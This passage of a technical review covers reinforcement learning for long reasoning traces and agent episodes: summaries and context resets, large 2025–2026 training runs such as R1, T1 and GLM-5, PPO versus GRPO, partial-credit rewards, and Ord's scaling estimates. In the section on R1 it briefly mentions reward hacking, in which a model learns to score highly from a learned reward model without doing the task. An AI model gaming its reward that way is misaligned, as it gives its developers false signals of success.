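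Losing information between traces matters more when the task depends on many separate details. Wu and colleagues expect their method to do poorly on search-heavy problems. If the model has ruled out a thousand scattered candidates, a 2,048-token summary has room for about two tokens on each, and the next turn may try the same ones again. *The Markovian Thinker* tested a similar problem, crosswords, in which the model must remember every word it has filled in. Two large models that had not been trained to reason in chunks did about as well that way as with one long trace on 7×7 grids, but worse on 14×14 grids. Training might narrow that gap, but a state of fixed size will be too small for a large enough grid.

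Ma and colleagues let the agent look up details from its stored memory after a reset, so a thin summary does less harm. The timing of resets may also matter. On the BrowseComp subset, the agent scored 65.2 per cent when it chose when to reset and 55.0 per cent when the program forced a reset at 90 per cent of the context limit. But the agent's first reset typically came at about 67,000 tokens and the program's at 231,000, so forcing resets earlier might have worked as well as letting the agent choose.

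To train the model to write better summaries, Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary by the share of later traces that reached the right answer from it. Training on summaries alone did not improve the model, and adding it to the usual training made the result worse. They blame credit assignment, because a faithful summary of a hard problem gets no reward if the next trace still fails. Their reward for traces has a related weakness. It scores each trace only on its own answer, so a turn spent testing ideas that would help two turns later counts as a failure.

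## Reports from large training runs, and estimates drawn from them

Most of the training comparisons so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because few researchers can afford to train a large model several times. Companies train models more than a hundred times that size, with contexts of up to a million tokens, and usually publish one technical report on each. Such a report can show that a large run stayed stable and improved the model's scores, but it can rarely show which parts of the training method mattered, because developers seldom repeat such a run with only one thing changed. Developers also choose what to publish, so the few failures they describe are especially informative.

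### The 2025 runs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, by applying GRPO directly to a pre-trained model. The average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 updates, or about one extra token per update. The reward included no bonus for length. Longer attempts probably succeeded more often, but GRPO's division by length can also lengthen traces while a model fails most of its problems.

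The released R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem. After an update in May 2025 it used about 23,000, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 70 to 87.5 per cent. DeepSeek credited extra compute and algorithmic changes that it did not specify, so it is unclear whether the longer traces caused the gain.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, reconstructs the choices behind R1 from DeepSeek's account. The developers avoided learned reward models because, in large-scale training, a model can learn to get high scores from them without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. Early in the project, they also tried process rewards and a tree search over partial solutions, but gave up on both.

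Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 with reinforcement learning on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its developers continued unfinished rollouts in later updates and added a length penalty, which they phased in because it slowed learning early on. They also transferred the model's reasoning skill to a model with short traces, so the compute for long traces went mostly into training rather than everyday use.

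MiniMax designed the M1 network for long rollouts. Most of its layers use a form of attention whose compute per token does not grow with context length, so the total compute for generation in those layers grows linearly with length rather than quadratically. MiniMax estimated that the reinforcement learning cost about $535,000, the price of renting 512 H800 GPUs for three weeks. That is roughly 258,000 GPU-hours, or 68 times the hours that DeepScaleR needed on older A100 GPUs. The estimate excludes pre-training and any earlier attempts, so it is closer to the cost of repeating the run than to the cost of developing the method.

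### T1 and partial credit

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, describe a large run at Tencent along with several failed attempts. T1 is a model that operates a computer terminal. It has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for any one token. It can make more than 300 tool calls on a single task, but its training episodes were much shorter on average. They grew from about 10 turns and 11,500 tokens to about 21 turns and 18,000 tokens, under a context limit of 84,000 tokens.

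Yang and colleagues ran PPO three times at this scale. The first run started from the base model, which solved 43.8 per cent of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The other two started from a model that had already learned from successful examples and solved 49.4 per cent.

| Starting model | Training tasks | Reward | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 43.8% | 14,601 public tasks | pass or fail | 47.2% |
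| Supervised, 49.4% | 37,484 synthetic tasks | tests passed | 59.9% |
| Supervised, 49.4% | 15,000 selected synthetic tasks | tests passed | 64.0% |

The pass-or-fail run gained 3.4 points, while imitation had gained 5.6. The run never reached the supervised model's score, but it started below that score, so the result does not show that pass-or-fail rewards cannot improve a supervised model.

The later runs counted how many of a task's automatic checks the agent's work passed. With $P$ checks passed, the reward is

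$$r=\frac{P}{20}.$$

The divisor is the same for every task and is near the ninetieth percentile of the number of checks per task. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, although both are half of the task. Yang and colleagues wanted this difference because they had designed harder tasks to have more checks, each requiring a similar amount of work. Half a solution to a very large task can earn more than a full solution to a typical one, because the median task has only four checks and can earn at most 0.2.

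A graded reward can also carry more information than a pass-or-fail one. With four checks, the number passed has five possible values and so carries at most 2.3 bits, compared with the one bit that Ord allowed for a pass-or-fail outcome. That is still very little information per token in an episode of 18,000 tokens. The main benefit of a graded reward is probably that hard tasks no longer return 0 every time.

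The experiments cannot confirm this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the pass-or-fail run differed from the other two in its reward, tasks and starting model, and in whether training replayed the model's internal routing choices. The tasks clearly mattered, since the two runs with graded rewards differ by 4.1 points. The final score is also somewhat inflated, because it is the best of the checkpoints that the developers evaluated on the benchmark itself every ten updates. But 64.0 per cent is 57 tasks, compared with 44 for the supervised model, and every checkpoint in the run scored at least 55 per cent, so the improvement is real even if its exact size is uncertain.

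The gain was smaller on longer tasks. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which gives partial credit, the average score rose from 23.6 to 27.9. The finished model also averaged 94 turns per task in testing, compared with 31 for the supervised model. On six tasks that it failed, it used between 164 and 473 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40 on those tasks, though it had a larger context and reasoning switched on.

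### Why T1's developers dropped GRPO

Before settling on PPO, Yang and colleagues tried GRPO on the selected tasks with the same reward and the same number of GPUs. The training reward fluctuated without a trend, and the model solved 46 of the 89 test tasks at both update 10 and update 20. PPO had reached 50 by update 10. They blame GRPO's group average for three problems on long episodes:

- Groups in which every episode earns the same reward teach the model nothing.
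- Sampling each task several times leaves room for fewer different tasks.
- A group cannot finish until its slowest episode does.

The argument about equal rewards is weaker here than it looks, because partial credit usually gives different rewards to episodes that all fail. The other two arguments are sound, but the test lasted only ten updates. The gap of four tasks is only slightly larger than the spread of about three tasks that the developers saw when they evaluated one checkpoint repeatedly. Their choice is more credible because it agrees with the controlled terminal-agent runs of Wei and colleagues, in which PPO led GRPO by 5.9 points at T1's batch size of 512.

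The critic needed training beforehand. Yang and colleagues measured its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in reward that it predicts, which is negative when the critic does worse than a constant guess. An untrained critic started at −33.6 and stayed negative for about half of the logged updates, so it added noise to the gradient. A critic first trained on the public tasks stayed between 0.71 and 0.86. They also set λ to 1, so the critic served only as a baseline. In experiments with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, a better critic did not raise the reward, so they examined the tasks and the reward instead.

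### When length is a symptom

In the 27-billion-parameter experiments, a reward for passed tests also lengthened episodes, because the agent kept going to pass more checks. Episodes grew beyond 50 turns despite a simple length penalty. The large model's episodes levelled off on their own after about 60 updates.

In another run, a software mistake made episodes longer. When an agent's context fills up, the system asks it to summarise its history. A mismatch between two settings made 98.3 per cent of the full summaries fail, so the agent kept only a fragment of its notes and repeated finished work. The average episode grew from 22 turns to 30. A length penalty would have penalised the agent for the extra turns without fixing the summaries.

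T1 is also an exception to the rule that generation takes most of the compute. Yang and colleagues report about 16 minutes of generation and 41 minutes of training per update, with roughly half the GPUs assigned to each. Generation therefore took only 28 per cent of the GPU time, compared with about 80 per cent in the terminal runs of Wei and colleagues. PPO had to update two networks of 122 billion parameters, and with episodes this long the GPUs had too little memory to process many at once.

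### What other developers disclosed in 2026

Most developers kept the group average for episodes at least as long as T1's. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai describes separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning and for agents. DeepSeek used GRPO for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, and used group averages again for its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for very long agent episodes that Alibaba used to train a Qwen model of 2.4 trillion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of open models trained on whole multi-turn episodes.

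| Run | Advantage | Generation and updates |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5*, reasoning | GRPO, groups of 32 | take turns |
| *GLM-5*, agents | reward minus group average | overlap fully; trainer drops outdated rollouts |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO | interrupted rollouts resume where they stopped |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | reward minus average at the same effort level | overlap in nearly all runs |
| *QWENGYRE* | group average, no critic | GPUs switch between the two as needed |
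| *K2-Horizon* | variant of GRPO | lag of one update, or full overlap with a limit of five |
| *T1* | critic, λ = 1 | lag of one update |

The lengths are harder to compare. DeepSeek raised the maximum context in reinforcement learning to a million tokens for V4.1-Flash and found that this kept improving scores on the longest tasks. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) also has a million-token context. Alibaba's episodes averaged about 700,000 tokens, but that figure counts earlier text again each time the model rereads it, so the model wrote far less. In Moonshot's earlier *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the agent instead divides a complex task among several agents that work at the same time, which should keep each agent's trace shorter.

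Z.ai's groups of 32 suit the problems it chose, which its previous model rarely or never solved. At a success rate of 5 per cent, 19 per cent of groups of 32 are degenerate, compared with 66 per cent of groups of eight. With 20,000-token traces, a group of 32 uses 640,000 tokens per prompt. Z.ai still divides each response's loss by its length, as the original GRPO does.

### Systems that favour short rollouts

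DeepSeek's cluster may interrupt any job at any time, and its engineers point out that restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch biases the training data towards short ones, because these are more likely to finish before the next interruption. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens half the time and 20,000 the other half, at 50 tokens per second, and interruptions arrive at random every 800 seconds on average. About 99 per cent of the short rollouts finish uninterrupted, but only 61 per cent of the long ones do. If the system starts a fresh attempt after each interruption, long rollouts make up 38 per cent of the training data instead of 50. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token as the model writes it and resuming interrupted rollouts from the last saved token.

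Limits on policy lag have a similar effect. Z.ai drops a rollout if the oldest model version that wrote part of it is too far behind the current one. K2-Horizon's limit is five updates. With an update every 100 seconds, a 20,000-token rollout stays within that limit, but a 40,000-token rollout spans about eight updates and is dropped. T1's system starts 560 episodes, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. Yang and colleagues admit that the cancelled episodes include many of the hardest tasks, which partial credit was meant to help with.

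Wang and colleagues try to avoid both idle GPUs and a long lag. Their scheduler moves GPUs from generation to training as episodes finish, while keeping enough of them on generation to serve the unfinished episodes. If the system keeps $\varphi$ extra batches of rollouts in progress and makes $\mu$ updates before sending out new weights, the average lag is

$$\varphi+\frac{\mu-1}{2}.$$

One extra batch and four updates give a lag of 2.5. Keeping more episodes in progress supplies the training GPUs more steadily, but the data is older. At the same lag, the system finished training 1.21 to 1.85 times as fast as one that alternates between generating episodes and training, and 1.38 to 1.78 times as fast as one with a fixed split between the two, with matching scores.

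The 2.4-trillion-parameter model's score on NL2RepoBench, a test of building whole software repositories, rose from 52.5 to 58.5 per cent in 48 updates, but there was no comparison run with a different algorithm. When an agent summarises its history or hands work to other agents, its episode splits into several paths. Wang and colleagues train on a limited number of these, give each the whole episode's advantage, and weight every episode equally. In web-search experiments, however, Ma and colleagues found that equal weights across all segments made their agent reset its context ever earlier. Alibaba's system gives preference to the main agent's paths, which may matter, but nobody has tested the two designs on the same task.

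### Choosing the length of a trace

DeepSeek controls length through the reward. For V4, it trained separate specialists for different reasoning modes, each with its own length penalty and context window. V4.1-Flash instead has one set of weights and reads an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100 in its instructions. During training, the reward loses

$$\min\Bigl\{C_{\max},\;k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\Bigr\},\qquad k(b)=k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau},$$

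where $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ a reference length, $C_{\max}$ the largest possible deduction, and $k_0$ the penalty rate at the lowest effort level $b_{\min}$. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast the rate falls as effort rises.

With illustrative values of $k_0=0.4$, $b_{\min}=25$, $\tau=25$ and $L_{\text{norm}}=20{,}000$, the 20,000-token algebra solution loses 0.40 in reward at effort 25 and 0.02 at effort 100. The 500-token solution loses at most 0.01. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the long solution has a higher expected reward than the short one only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 39 percentage points at effort 25, or about 2 at effort 100. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt at the same effort level.

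Both DeepSeek and Z.ai finish with *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes a response and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of a stronger or more specialised teacher. This gives a long trace feedback at every token. It also removes the need for groups, and Z.ai reduced its group size to 1 for this stage. DeepSeek found that comparing model and teacher only on the sampled token still gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. Comparing their probabilities over the whole vocabulary gave steadier gradients.

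DeepSeek says it used no new training algorithm for V4.1-Flash and credits essentially all the gains to larger and more varied sets of tasks that a program can check. This is consistent with T1's results, where the choice of tasks made a visible difference. But this is one developer's experience with a fixed recipe, and without ablations it is not enough to show that the algorithm hardly matters.

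### Ord's estimate of how reinforcement learning scales

Developers rarely publish how much performance improves with more reinforcement learning compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord tried to estimate this from OpenAI's charts. OpenAI's o1 announcement plotted accuracy on the AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used to answer the questions. Both compute axes are logarithmic and unnumbered, but each spans a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 per cent with more training compute and from about 20 to 80 per cent with more compute for answering.

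Ord takes the training line to be half as steep as the answering line, so matching a 100-fold increase in answering compute needs a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Straight lines through the rounded figures would give about 4,300-fold. But accuracy cannot go above 100 per cent, so Ord treats the lines as the middle of an S-shaped curve. Converting the percentages to log-odds, which straightens such a curve, gives rises of 1.37 for training and 2.77 for answering, a ratio of almost exactly two.

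Later charts show roughly the same pattern. Across the training curves for o1 and o3, accuracy rose from 26 to 88 per cent as training compute increased by a factor of about 10,000. On other tests, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning. Ord also estimates that an improvement equal to one GPT generation, which took about 100 times as much pre-training, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

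These gains added little to total training compute while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises that to only 10 per cent. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies total compute by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and expected the other leading companies to have room for about one more tenfold increase before further scaling added heavily to their total. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching models to use traces about 30 times as long, which moves much of the compute from training to every later use.

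Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the main reply in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs but is cautious about the 10,000 figure because it relies on slopes read from a few points on unlabelled axes. Better methods can also change the slope. In a separate study at much smaller scale, one algorithm's accuracy rose more than twice as much as GRPO's for the same increase in compute. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost.

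It also argues that longer traces will probably not stay expensive. Reaching about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell to about a third over those eight months.

### Could growing traces explain the slope?

Ord connects the poor scaling with how little information each token of a rollout provides. This inefficiency must grow during training to explain the poor scaling, because needing 10,000 times as much compute at every point would shift the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. Traces that lengthen during training would have this effect.

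If the average trace lengthens in proportion to the number of updates $n$, as it roughly did in R1-Zero, the compute per update grows in proportion to $n$ and the total compute in proportion to $n^2$. A hundred times the compute then allows ten times as many updates. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with traces of constant length. More generally, if length grows as $n^k$, the slope is divided by $k+1$.

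R1-Zero's figures come close to this. If traces start at 500 tokens and grow by one token per update, going from 800 updates to 8,000 multiplies the tokens generated by about 50, which makes the slope about 1.7 times shallower instead of twice. Growth in attention compute would raise that factor again. Longer traces could therefore explain the whole gap that Ord found between training and answering compute, if updates were otherwise as productive as extra thinking. They would explain only part of the gap with pre-training, where Ord's figures imply a slope three times as shallow.

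Two of the explanation's assumptions are shaky. OpenAI has not said how its traces grew, and performance may not follow the logarithm of the number of updates. If the explanation is right, the extra penalty should disappear once traces stop growing, because compute and updates then rise in proportion. T1's episodes levelled off after about 60 updates, and its benchmark score then rose from about 56 to 64 per cent by update 110. But the run is too short, and a score on 89 tasks too noisy, to measure a slope.
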